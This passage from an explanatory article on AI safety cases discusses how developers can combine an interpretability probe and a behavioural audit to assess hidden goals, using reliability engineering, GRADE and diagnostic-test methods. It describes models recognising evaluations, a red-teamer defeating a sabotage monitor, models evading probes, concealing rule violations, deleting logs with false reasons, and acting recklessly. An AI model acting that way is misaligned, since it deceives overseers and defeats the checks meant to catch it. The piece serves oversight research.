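In the running example, suppose the audit and the probe both miss the same 4 of the 24 planted-behaviour models, or 17%. With steering, the audit catches three of those four and still catches all the models it caught before. In that case, evaluation awareness caused most of the shared misses, at least for these planted goals, and only 1 model in 24 gets past both methods. If the steered audit still passes 95% of ordinary models, the probability that a model has such a goal despite two clean results is about 0.3% instead of 1.1%.

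Deception and power-seeking changed little when Anthropic steered Mythos Preview this way, but the company says it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal such misalignment if the model had it. It also didn't use steering in its most realistic tests, which gave the model real tools on isolated computers.

For this reason, the company relies mainly on monitoring real use by its own staff, which gives the model no test to recognise. Such use covers few extreme situations, so the company also needs steering to help with the rest. Combining the two methods is sensible because they have different weaknesses, although a model can also treat a real environment as a simulation, as Mythos 5 later did.

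### Multi-legged arguments

In safety engineering, a multi-legged argument supports one claim by two or more separate routes. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes each leg as evidence and assumptions that together support a claim with a certain confidence.

One of their examples is a protection system that responds correctly to 4,603 test demands in a row. This gives 99% confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided that the tests represent real demands. If engineers are only 99% sure of that assumption, and cautiously treat the claim as false whenever the assumption is, their doubt about the claim rises from 1% to about 2%:

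0.01 × 0.99 + 0.01 ≈ 0.02

More tests can reduce the first term but not the second, so testing alone can't bring the doubt below 1%. A second leg that doesn't need the same assumption can reduce the doubt further. Engineers could, for instance, prove mathematically that the software meets its specification. The proof would depend on the specification being right, but not on the tests being representative.

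If each leg alone gives 90% confidence, the two together give 99% only if they are independent, which Bloomfield and Littlewood think is unlikely in practice. But they say a second leg could in theory add more confidence than an independent one would, if its designers know the first leg's weaknesses and target them. In the running example, a probe designed to find what the audit overlooks might miss only 10% of the models that the audit missed. Two clean results would then leave a probability of 0.2%.

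The UK's nuclear regulator has long expected the safety case for a computer-based safety system to have two parts, called legs. The first, production excellence, covers how well the developer specified, designed and built the system. The second, independent confidence-building, covers checks on the finished system by people who didn't build it. The safety case for the Sizewell B reactor's emergency shutdown software had two such legs.

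By that standard, the audit and the probe would both belong to the second leg, since both examine the finished model. The first leg would be evidence about training, such as how the developer screened training environments for tasks that reward cheating. A developer with only an audit and a probe may therefore lack the first leg.

### When a second leg helps little or does harm

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much a second line of evidence, or "leg", adds to confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The two legs were testing without failures and a successful mathematical verification. The testing could mislead if the method for judging test results was wrong, the verification could mislead if the specification was wrong, and these two doubts could be linked.

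| Example | Doubt after verification | Doubt after testing | Doubt after both | Product of the separate doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12% | 12% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| Second | 12% | 7.4% | 6.2% | 0.9% |

In the first example, the second leg removed nearly two-thirds of the doubt. In the second example, verification removed only about a sixth of the doubt that remained after testing. Multiplying the separate doubts would have made both cases look much stronger than they were.

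In a third example, the second leg reduced confidence. Testing had raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but successful verification then lowered it to 96.7%, even though verification alone would have raised it. Littlewood and Wright had cautiously assumed that verification always succeeds when the specification is wrong, but it rarely succeeded when the specification was right, because few systems were perfect. Success therefore increased the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. They concede that some of the example's numbers look unrealistic, and take no position on whether the effect occurs in practice.

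The same thing could happen in the running example. With the 30% transfer doubt from the single-result calculation, the probe's miss rate rises from 25% to 44.5%, so its misses could include every model that the audit misses. If they do, a model with a hidden goal that has passed the audit is certain to pass the probe, while a model without one passes 90% of the time. A clean result from the probe would then raise the probability of a hidden goal from 1.6% to 1.8%. Also, if the probe normally gives a few weak readings on any model, a result with none may mean that somebody connected it wrongly.

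### Common-cause failure

Engineers who can't measure the dependence between redundant parts often use the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety work in the 1970s. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each part's failures come from causes that disable all the parts at once, such as a flood or a maintenance mistake. If each of two identical parts fails with probability *Q*, both fail with a probability of about

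*βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

Suppose a pump fails once in 1,000 demands. Two independent pumps would both fail once in a million demands. With a *β* of 10%, they both fail about once in 10,000, almost always because of a shared cause.

In the running example, *β* could be the share of the probe's misses whose cause also makes the audit fail, with the other misses independent. After two clean results, the probability of a hidden goal is 0.7% if *β* is 30% and 1.0% if it is 60%. A *β* of 10% would hardly matter, because both methods miss so many models independently, but it would matter much more if the methods improved. If each missed only 1% of models with a hidden goal, 1 in 10,000 would get past both if the misses were independent, but slightly more than 1 in 1,000 would if *β* were 10%.

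For the same reason, adding more tests can reduce the probability of a hidden goal only so far. If 5% of hidden goals are invisible to every method in the safety case, clean results can't lower a 5% prior probability of a hidden goal below about 0.26%.

For hardware, engineers can estimate *β* from failure records or by scoring a design on factors such as physical separation and differences in technology. Nobody has comparable records for AI audits. Testing alone also couldn't justify a *β* of zero where a case needs extremely low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concluded that experiments can't establish independence between programs at those rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A developer should therefore choose a cautious value for *β* and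 show how the conclusion changes with it.

Red-teaming is particularly useful here because a red team can look for a single weakness that defeats several layers. According to *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI told the workshop that in the most advanced commercial systems, his red team now typically finds that all but one of the layers of protection against misuse fail. A single new technique could therefore defeat the whole system's protections.

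Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring show how far average detection rates can mislead. The company compared two versions of a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.6, one of which reasoned in writing before it answered. In a standard set of sabotage attempts by a model that could also reason in writing, the two versions missed 6% and 3%. If these misses were independent, about 1 attempt in 550 would get past both. But a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring, and the best strategy from that exercise got past either version almost every time.

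The developer in the running example could similarly ask its red team to build a model that has a planted behaviour but still passes both the audit and the probe. If the team can do this quickly, the probe's clean result should add little weight to the safety case beyond the audit's.

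## Grade the evidence when no defensible number exists

In the running example, the probability of a hidden goal after two clean results ranges from 0.2% to 1.8%, depending on the assumptions. The developer has no good data for choosing a figure within this range. It could report the whole range in the safety case, or leave out the numbers and describe the strength of the evidence in words. Lawyers and safety engineers have argued for years about which is more misleading. Medicine has a widely used system for grading evidence in words that the developer can borrow.

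### The shoe marks in R v T

In 2010 the Court of Appeal in England allowed an appeal by a man known as T against his murder conviction. A prosecution expert had found "a moderate degree of scientific support" for the claim that T's Nike trainers had made marks at the crime scene.

The expert had reached this phrase by calculation, according to *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011). A fifth of the shoes in the Forensic Science Service's records had the same sole pattern, which gave a likelihood ratio of 5. The expert calculated three more ratios, for size, wear and damage, and multiplied all four to get about 100. The expert left all of this out of the report and testimony, and under cross-examination instead quoted national sales figures, which suggest that fewer than one pair of sports shoes in 300 had that pattern. On those figures, the pattern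 alone would have had a ratio above 300.

The court objected both to the calculation and to its being hidden. The records covered only 8,122 shoes, while people in the UK buy about 42 million pairs a year, so the court thought the formula gave a false appearance of precision. It ruled that experts should not use likelihood ratios except for DNA and possibly other fields with a firm statistical base. A footwear examiner could say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, or give a firmer opinion based on experience. According to *T, Regina v*, a digest of the case, the examiner then had to call the opinion subjective and avoid the word "scientific".

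Redmayne and colleagues agree that the expert should have disclosed the calculation, but they reject the rest. "Could have made" is true of any shoe with the right sole, and a jury may hear it as "probably made". An expert who relies on experience is also relying on data, but those data are in the expert's memory, where nobody can check them. Numbers let a second expert check each step and make it less likely that one expert's "moderate" means the same as another's "very strong". A small sample isn't necessarily a bad one either, since opinion polls question about 1,000 voters out of tens of millions. The service's records came from people suspected of offences, so they may have been a better comparison for T than national sales. *The likelihood ratio framework and forensic evidence in court* adds that the framework is a form of logic and doesn't depend on databases.

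The courts seem to have become slightly less strict since then. According to *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012), the later judgment in R v South lets an expert express a likelihood ratio in words when its exact value is uncertain, provided the expert doesn't call it scientific.

The statisticians have the better argument, because a verdict in words rests on the same assumptions and makes them harder to challenge. But the court was right to ask where the data came from. Redmayne and colleagues make that question more useful by asking whether the data are good enough for the particular conclusion. The developer's 30 ordinary models may be enough to show that a flag is modest evidence of a hidden goal, but its 24 planted-behaviour models are not enough to show that a clean result leaves a probability of 1.4%.

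### Calculating confidence in a whole safety case

Safety engineers have had a similar dispute over methods that calculate how confident a reader should be in an entire argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve such methods for NASA and found that nine of them gave implausible answers in some examples.

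In one example, a system is judged safe because engineers have dealt with 21 hazards. When the evidence for one hazard collapsed, the calculated support for safety fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When Graydon and Holloway then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, support fell to 0.08, although nothing about the system had changed. With another method, lowering confidence in the hazard list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. A third method could give the top score to a hazard list compiled and checked by two incompetent engineers, because the score depended on whether information about their competence existed, not on what it showed.

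An AI safety case could go wrong in the same way if a developer averages twenty well-supported claims about behaviour with one unsupported claim about hidden goals, because the average will still look good.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues applied two simple methods of estimating confidence to part of a frontier AI safety case. This part claimed that a developer would detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. For the claim to hold, seven components all had to be true. With illustrative confidence values for each component, one method put confidence in the claim at about 20% and the other at zero. To reach 95%, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), and a complete safety case has many more than seven components.

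The team also looked for a repeatable way to choose the input values. It had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model play different experts and estimate how likely various objections to the safety case were to hold. For seven of the eight objections, the answers were between 62% and 73%, and they barely changed over ten runs. But a repeatable method can still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that someone who always reports "medium" confidence is perfectly repeatable. The team had first tested the panel on 100 forecasting questions, where it did well, but those were about public events with known outcomes. The team concluded that the numbers were hard to defend, though producing them could improve the safety case.

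Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby designed both methods the team used, but no longer recommend either for general use. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they explain that the methods give very low figures for almost any large argument, whatever its quality. They still defend using numbers, but only after reviewers have judged the argument sound. If hardly anyone believed the list of hazards was complete, the safety case would fail that review, before any calculation.

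Vague words and numerical estimates can both mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious worries about the seals. A developer can reduce both dangers by using numbers to identify which assumptions matter and judging separately whether the evidence for those assumptions is good enough.

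### How GRADE works

Panels that write medical guidelines often make that separate judgement with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluation). For each estimate, such as how far a drug lowers the risk of a stroke, they rate their certainty that the true value is close to it:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| High | The true value is very probably close to the estimate |
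| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | It may well be substantially different |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different |

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating. The panel then looks for five kinds of problem and lowers the rating by one level for a serious problem or two for a very serious one. Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers ran a study, for example if doctors knew which patients had received the drug. Inconsistency means studies disagree and nobody can explain why. Indirectness means the studies involved different patients, treatments or outcomes from those the panel cares about. Imprecision means the confidence interval is so wide that the best decision would depend on which end was closer to the truth. Publication bias means researchers probably left unfavourable results unpublished.

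For diagnostic tests, panels rate the evidence on sensitivity and the false positive rate separately, because missing a disease does different harm from a false alarm. A study of a test can start with a high rating without being randomised if it includes patients whose diagnosis is in real doubt and compares the test with a sound reference standard. Panels also ask whether accuracy leads to better health. A very accurate test for an untreatable disease may not help anyone, and panels count this as indirectness.

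GRADE still requires judgement, and two panels can grade the same evidence differently. But each panel has to give a reason for every level it marks the evidence down, so people who disagree can see where their judgements differ.

### Grading the probe's clean result

In the running example, the estimate to grade is the probe's 75% sensitivity, because the strength of a clean result depends mainly on how many hidden goals the probe misses. Suppose the developer chose the test models, ran the probe itself, and disclosed every trial.

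| Reason to rate down | Judgement | Levels lost |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The staff who ran the probe knew which models had planted goals, and up to 4 of the 24 may have had only a reflex | 1 |
| Inconsistency | There is only one trial, so there are no others for it to disagree with | 0 |
| Indirectness | Every hidden goal in the trial was planted | 2 |
| Imprecision | The interval for sensitivity runs from 53% to 90%, so a clean result could leave a probability above or below the company's 1% limit | 1 |
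| Publication bias | The developer disclosed all its trials | 0 |

Starting from high, the evidence loses four levels. Since there are only three to lose, its grade is very low.

Taking off two levels for indirectness is the judgement most open to dispute. Two findings support it. Published results vary greatly with how researchers plant a behaviour, and three interpretability tools did not help predict behaviour that nobody had planted. A more lenient reviewer might take off only one level for indirectness and none for bias, which would give a grade of "low".

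If the developer ran a blind trial on several hundred models that outsiders chose, the grade would rise only to low. The trial would remove the problems of bias and imprecision, but every hidden goal would still be planted. To reach moderate, the developer would need more direct evidence. For example, it could plant goals by many different methods, including some that resemble ordinary training, and show that the probe's sensitivity hardly changes. A few confirmed cases of goals that arose by accident would be stronger evidence, but nobody has a supply of these.

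The false positive rate of 10% also gets a poor grade at first, because its interval is wide and the trial had the same risk of bias. But the developer can improve this grade with fairly little effort by running the probe on many harmless variants of the new model, since these are close to the models the developer cares about. A flag could then become moderately good evidence, while a clean result would still be graded low or very low.

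A grade of very low doesn't mean that the probe is bad or that the model probably has a hidden goal. The probe might catch 95% of accidental goals, but the grade would stay very low until somebody had evidence of that.

GRADE was developed for studies of patients, who rarely try to defeat a test, so none of its five reasons for downgrading evidence was written for a model that hides its goal from the probe. A reviewer could treat this possibility as indirectness if no model in the trial hid its goal, but stating the specific doubt may be clearer.

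### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, is designed to record such doubts. The developer first builds a positive case, in which evidence supports claims and those claims support larger ones. Reviewers then search for defeaters. These include rebutting defeaters, which are direct evidence that a claim is false, as well as the undermining and undercutting kinds. Finally, the developer lists the remaining doubts and must show that they pose negligible risk.

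The positive case separates what was measured from what it means. In the running example, the measured claim is that the probe's score stayed below its threshold, and the useful claim is that the model has no hidden goal. The developer has to justify the step from the first to the second and state any conditions, such as that the probe works on models of this kind.

The evidence must also distinguish the useful claim from its negation. With a 5% prior, the reviewers were already 95% confident that the model had no hidden goal, and the clean result raised this to 98.6%. A safety case that quotes only the 98.6% overstates how much the probe contributed. If the developer had disconnected the probe so that it never flagged anything, the reviewers would still have been 95% confident. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use measures such as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is zero for the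 disconnected probe. They ask how probable the claim is only after the evidence has passed this check.

A claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. This prevents the failure that Graydon and Holloway found, in which strong evidence about twenty hazards hid the lack of evidence about one.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend giving the search for defeaters to people whose job is to find flaws, including outsiders, because the people who write a safety case want it to succeed. They mention a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

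### Five defeaters for the clean result

1. **The probe didn't examine the right model.** Staff may have run it on an earlier version or read the wrong layer. This undermines the evidence. The developer can answer it with logs that identify the exact model and settings, and by planting a goal in a copy of the new model and checking that the same set-up flags it.
2. **Accidental goals may look different from planted ones.** The probe may have learned to detect traces of the fine-tuning that researchers used to plant goals. This undercuts the step from evidence to claim. Tests on goals planted by several methods, and on ordinary models with similar but harmless fine-tuning, would provide a partial answer. A full answer needs confirmed examples of accidental goals.
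3. **The goal may have been inactive.** If the model pursues its goal only when it has a chance to succeed, the probe may have read thousands of sessions in which there was nothing to find. The developer would have to run the probe on sessions that offer realistic opportunities, and show that it catches planted goals that are equally selective.
4. **Training may have taught the model to evade the probe.** This could happen if the developer used the probe's scores as a training signal, or kept whichever version of the model scored best. Training records can show whether it did either. A new probe, built from different examples after training had finished, would be a further check.
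5. **The model has already acted covertly.** Suppose that in one session it deleted part of a log and gave a false reason. This rebuts the claim directly, whatever the probe reported. The developer has to find out why the model did it, for instance by changing details of the session and running it again, and show that a hidden goal is not the explanation.

The developer can probably resolve the first and fourth defeaters with good records. The third takes more work. The second will remain, and it is too serious to dismiss as negligible. Under Assurance 2.0, the probe therefore does not support the claim that the model has no hidden goal.

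If the developer resolves the other four, it can instead claim only that the model has no active goal of the kinds planted in the trial. This claim is worth including, but the safety case also needs other evidence about accidental goals, or an argument that the developer could contain the damage from one.

Some AI developers may find this too strict, because few claims about frontier models will survive if every serious doubt blocks a claim. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI evaluations often have no stable true answer to compare with, so developers have to rely on statistics and comparisons with existing systems. But having few surviving claims seems to reflect the evidence on hidden goals accurately, and a developer can still decide to deploy for other reasons, as long as it says so.

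### Check that the decision-maker understands the evidence

A grade or a list of defeaters is useful only if the person who approves the deployment understands it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. This risk is growing because AI can now write a convincing safety case that nobody has thought through.

In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed that reviewers also assess the decision-maker's understanding. The decision-maker signs a Personal Understanding Statement claiming that they understand the system, the safety argument and the decision well enough, including why they view the decision the way they do. They support the claim by showing that they can explain the material, reason with it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise their view. They also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

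To check whether the decision-maker understands the evidence behind the clean result, a reviewer could ask what would happen to the 1.4% probability if the probe caught only 30% of accidental goals. The decision-maker should know that it would rise to nearly 4%, above the company's limit, but if they have read only the summary, they may not know that it would change at all.

The proposal also requires the developer to list its simplifications and explain why each is "true enough" for the decision. One simplification in the running example is that the probe detects all hidden goals equally well. That is true enough for choosing which transcripts to read first, but not for claiming that no hidden goal exists.

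Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, where the main risk was scheming by the agent. They report that working out what the decision-maker needed to understand led them to change both the system and the safety argument. They designed tests of that understanding but didn't give them to anyone, so it isn't yet known whether the tests distinguish real understanding from rehearsed answers.

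### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, falls between full calculation and grading. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, which experts can rarely justify. In the conservative version, experts state only the few beliefs they are willing to defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

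Suppose an engineer is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses. The worst case consistent with this belief is that the system fails exactly once in 1,000 uses if the engineer is right, and every time if the engineer is wrong. The probability that it fails on the next use is then

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

or about 0.101. The engineer believes in a failure rate of one in 1,000 but can claim only about one in ten. Nearly all of the 0.101 comes from the 10% doubt. Even if the engineer were 90% sure that the system never failed, the figure would still be 0.1.

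Successful tests can quickly reduce doubt about a system. A single success rules out a system that always fails, and after 100 successes in a row, the worst case falls to about 0.0014. But this works only if the tests represent real use. If a model suspects it is being tested, most of the original doubt remains.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a less extreme version. If *P* is the probability that a safety argument is correct, the overall risk is

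*P* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *P*) × (risk without the argument)

Suppose the developer's complete safety case, if correct, shows that the probability of a hidden goal is at most 0.1%. The reviewers' overall estimate then depends on what they assume if the case is wrong. They could assume the worst, that the model has a hidden goal, or return to their prior of 5%.

| Confidence that the safety case is correct | If wrong, a hidden goal is certain | If wrong, return to the 5% prior |
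|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.10% |

Under the harsher assumption, the reviewers would need to be more than 99% sure of the safety case to meet the company's 1% limit. Probably no one could be that sure of a case that relies on interpretability tools.

If the only doubts are about the probe, the harsher assumption is unreasonable, because a faulty probe doesn't make a hidden goal more likely. It makes more sense to return to the 5% prior. With the 30% transfer doubt, this gives 0.7 × 1.4% + 0.3 × 5%, or about 2.5%, the same as Bayes' rule. But if the model may have learned to evade the probe, the probe is more likely to fail when there is a hidden goal, so 5% is too low. The reviewers should then choose a higher figure and explain why.

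In both versions, a small doubt about the argument can outweigh its result. If a developer is 90% sure of its case, improving the result from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the figures in the first row by less than 0.1 percentage points. The developer would do better to work on reducing its 10% doubt about the case.

### When to use numbers, grades or both

The developer should report numbers where it has counted errors on cases like the ones it cares about. Examples include the false positive rate on harmless variants of the new model and the number of false alarms staff will have to check each day. A confidence interval expresses most of the uncertainty in these numbers, so a grade adds little.

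When there are no relevant cases to count, as with sensitivity to accidental goals, the safety case should lead with the evidence grade and the reasons for it. If the summary gives a figure of 1.4%, people will keep quoting it after they have forgotten the caveats. The developer should still do the arithmetic and put it in an appendix, because it shows which assumptions could change the decision.

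A company with a numerical limit for deployment needs both a number, which shows what follows if the trial's error rates hold, and a grade for how far to trust those rates. The two should stay separate because nobody has established what probability a grade of "very low" corresponds to. A developer that wants a single cautious figure can use the conservative calculation instead, but should state what it assumed would happen if the argument was wrong.

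The developer should also decide which grade each use requires before anyone runs the probe. A very low grade is enough for choosing where to test. Moderate seems a reasonable minimum for counting a clean result as evidence that the model has no hidden goal. Without such a rule, the developer could deploy the model whatever the grade.

An entry for the clean result might read:

> The probe did not flag the model. In a trial on 24 models with planted goals, it missed 25% (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%). There is very low certainty that this rate applies to goals that arose by accident, mainly because the trial included no such goals. The company used the result to choose further tests and does not rely on it to show that the model has no hidden goal.

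## Decide what to do when the results disagree

In the running example, neither the probe nor the audit found a hidden goal. They could easily have disagreed, since the probe flags about one in ten models that don't have one. The developer should decide how to handle a disagreement before it sees one, because afterwards it will be tempted to believe whichever result lets it deploy.

### The probe flags a model that behaves well

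Suppose the probe flags the new model and the audit finds nothing. If the two methods err independently, the flag multiplies the odds of a hidden goal by 7.5 and the clean audit multiplies them by 0.32, so the probability of a hidden goal rises from 5% to about 11%. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the probability rises only to 6.5%, and with full overlap it falls to 2.7%. Overlap makes a flag from the probe alone weaker evidence because the audit would probably have caught any goal that the probe can catch.

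Running the same audit again is a poor way to settle the matter. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that if a model can recognise tests and adapt to them, its behaviour in a finite number of tests cannot identify its underlying alignment. The developer needs follow-ups that would come out differently under each explanation:

| Possible explanation | Follow-up | Result that supports the explanation |
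|---|---|---|
| Harmless training set off the probe | Run the probe on related models with similar harmless training | The probe flags many of them |
| The probe reacts to a topic, such as fiction about deception | Change the topic of the high-scoring transcripts but keep the opportunity to deceive | The score falls |
| The model holds back when it suspects a test | Suppress test awareness during the audit, or examine real use | Misbehaviour appears |
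| The audit never gave the goal a chance to show | Build new scenarios from the highest-scoring transcripts | Misbehaviour appears in the new scenarios |

It also helps to know whether the flagged problem could have been found without access to the model's internals. *Pando* (2026), a set of test models, compares each white-box method with a black-box method that has the same transcripts and budget. When the models explained their decisions faithfully, prompting them worked at least as well as every white-box method. When the explanations were missing or misleading, gradient-based attribution (which estimates how strongly each part of the input affects the answer) helped, but most white-box methods failed. The developer can make a similar comparison by giving a second investigator the same transcripts and time, but not the probe. If this investigator finds the same problem, the developer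 has evidence that people can check without trusting the probe.

Until the follow-ups are finished, the developer can say that the audit found no misbehaviour in its scenarios and that the developer hasn't yet explained a flag, but it can't claim that the model has no hidden goal. It could still argue for restricted use by assuming that the goal exists and showing that the model could do little damage under those restrictions.

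### The probe finds nothing in a model that behaves badly

When the audit reports misbehaviour but the probe finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal is about 17% if the errors are independent and 8% if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. These figures apply only to the hidden goal. If the misbehaviour is real, it is a hazard whatever its cause, even when the probe's result is clean.

A probe for hidden goals could correctly detect nothing even when a model behaves badly, because the model may be pursuing a goal that the user stated openly. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

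| Possible explanation | Follow-up | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The audit's judge was wrong, or the scenario left no acceptable option | Have people who didn't write the scenario read the transcripts | They find the behaviour harmless or unavoidable |
| The model misunderstood its situation | Correct the misunderstanding and run the scenario again | The misbehaviour stops |
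| The model pursued the user's goal recklessly | Change the user's goal | The misbehaviour changes to serve the new goal |
| The model has a goal that the probe can't detect | Keep the user's goal the same but change what the model could gain | The misbehaviour depends on the gain |

The developer should also check whether its interpretability tools register anything in sessions where its model is confirmed to have misbehaved, since these are test cases that nobody planted. *Alignment Assessment (Part 1)*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that interpretability tools regularly found signs of rule violation and concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning showed none. If a concealment detector registers nothing while a model is plainly concealing something, its clean results on other sessions deserve less weight.

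While the cause of the disagreement is unknown, the developer should publish the most cautious rating it considers defensible. Anthropic did this when it raised its misalignment rating to "low" in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating of "very low".

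### Two rules for combining tests

Doctors have two simple rules for combining a pair of tests. They can treat a patient as positive if either test is positive, which *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* also calls "believe the positive". Or they can require both tests to be positive, which is called "believe the negative". If *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the sensitivities, *F*₁ and *F*₂ are the false positive rates, and the tests err independently, the rules give:

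| Rule | Combined sensitivity | Combined false positive rate | Probe and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either positive | 1 − (1 − *S*₁)(1 − *S*₂) | 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) | 92.5% and 14.5% |
| Both positive | *S*₁ × *S*₂ | *F*₁ × *F*₂ | 52.5% and 0.5% |

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) applied the rules to a rapid COVID test and a laboratory test, in a simulation of 100,000 people of whom 20,000 were infected. Counting people as infected if either test was positive found 19,400 of the infections but gave 3,952 false alarms. Requiring both tests to be positive cut the false alarms to 48 but found only 12,600 infections. These results are the same whether the tests are run together or in sequence, and in either order. Running them in sequence saves effort, because some people need only the first test.

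*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives two limits that hold even if the errors aren't independent. If a positive on either test counts, the false positive rate can't exceed the sum of the two rates, here 15%. If both tests must be positive, the sensitivity can't fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus 100%, here 45%. Within these limits, shared errors can remove the whole benefit of a second test. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* describes patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers, so the pair would have had a sensitivity of 99% if the errors were independent. Instead, the second test missed the same cancer as the first and added 48 false alarms among 1,299 people without cancer.

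The developer should hold back and investigate a model if either method flags it, since a false alarm leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a miss could put a model with a hidden goal into use. Requiring flags from both methods suits decisions that are hard to reverse, such as scrapping a model because it has a hidden goal. It would be a bad rule for blocking release, because nearly half of the models with hidden goals would get through, and a model that passed would still have a 2.5% chance of having one.

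### Confirmation in HIV testing

HIV programmes require several positive results because a false diagnosis can mean unnecessary treatment for life. The World Health Organization's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) recommends a diagnosis only after three different tests in a row are positive. It cites a model of 100,000 people, 1% of whom are infected, in which requiring three positive results instead of two cuts false diagnoses from about 47 to about 1. Missed infections rise only from 10 to 12, and the cost rises by less than half a percent because few people need the later tests.

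WHO also tells countries to check beforehand whether the tests they plan to combine tend to give false positives on the same samples. If the sequence gives no clear result, the person repeats all of it after 14 days. A different health worker retests everyone diagnosed positive before treatment starts.

WHO advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree. In one study, tiebreakers caused 123 of 129 false positive diagnoses. Letting an activation oracle decide between the probe and the audit would create a similar problem, because a majority vote ignores how reliable each method is. Suppose the oracle has the same error rates as the probe and errs independently. If it finds nothing, two of the three methods favor a clean model, but the probability of a hidden goal is still 3.3%. If it flags the model, two of the three favor a hidden goal, but the probability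 is only 48%.

The HIV sequence works partly because the first test rarely misses an infection. The probe misses a quarter of the planted goals, so the developer should audit every model. If it audited only flagged models, at least a quarter of hidden goals would go undetected, however good the audit was.

### Set the limit from the costs of each mistake

The company in the running example deploys only when the probability of a hidden goal is below 1%, but we have not yet justified that limit. Doctors have a method for deriving such a limit. They treat a patient when the expected harm of not treating exceeds the expected harm of treating. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this method to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer.

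Let *p* be the probability of a hidden goal, *R* the cost of releasing a model that has one, and *D* the cost of delaying a model that doesn't. Releasing has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and delaying has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *D*. They are equal when

*p* = 1 / (1 + *R*/*D*)

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the same formula, with the benefit of treating a sick patient in place of *R* and the harm of treating a healthy one in place of *D*. If a wrongful release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. A ratio of 10 gives 9%, and a ratio of 1,000 gives 0.1%.

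With a limit of 1%, the decision after two clean results depends on the correlation between their errors, which developers rarely measure. The remaining probability is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 1.1% if their correlation is 0.5. The model would pass under both assumptions if a wrongful release were less than about 93 times as bad as a delay, and fail under both if it were more than about 217 times as bad. Few people could defend an estimate of that ratio to within a factor of two, so measuring the correlation precisely would not settle the argument. The developer also has a reason to choose a low ratio, because it bears most of the harm from a delay, while other people may bear much of the harm from a wrongful release.

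The decision is easier when the probe flags a model that passes the audit. At the trial's error rates, the probability is between 2.7% and 11% for any correlation from full overlap to none, which is above the limit. But even 11% is too low to justify scrapping the model. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* explains that doctors handle such cases by setting two thresholds. They rule the disease out below the lower one, treat it above the upper one, and do more tests in between.

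One more test of ordinary quality is unlikely to be enough. To lower the probability from 11% to 1%, a clean result would have to be about 12 times as likely for a model without a hidden goal as for a model with one. A test that passes 95% of models without a hidden goal would need to catch about 92% of hidden goals, including those the audit missed. Explaining the flag would help more, for instance by showing that harmless training sets off the probe just as often as a hidden goal does. But that would only return the probability to 1.6%, where the clean audit left it, so the company would still need other evidence before deploying.

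### How knowing one result changes the reading of another

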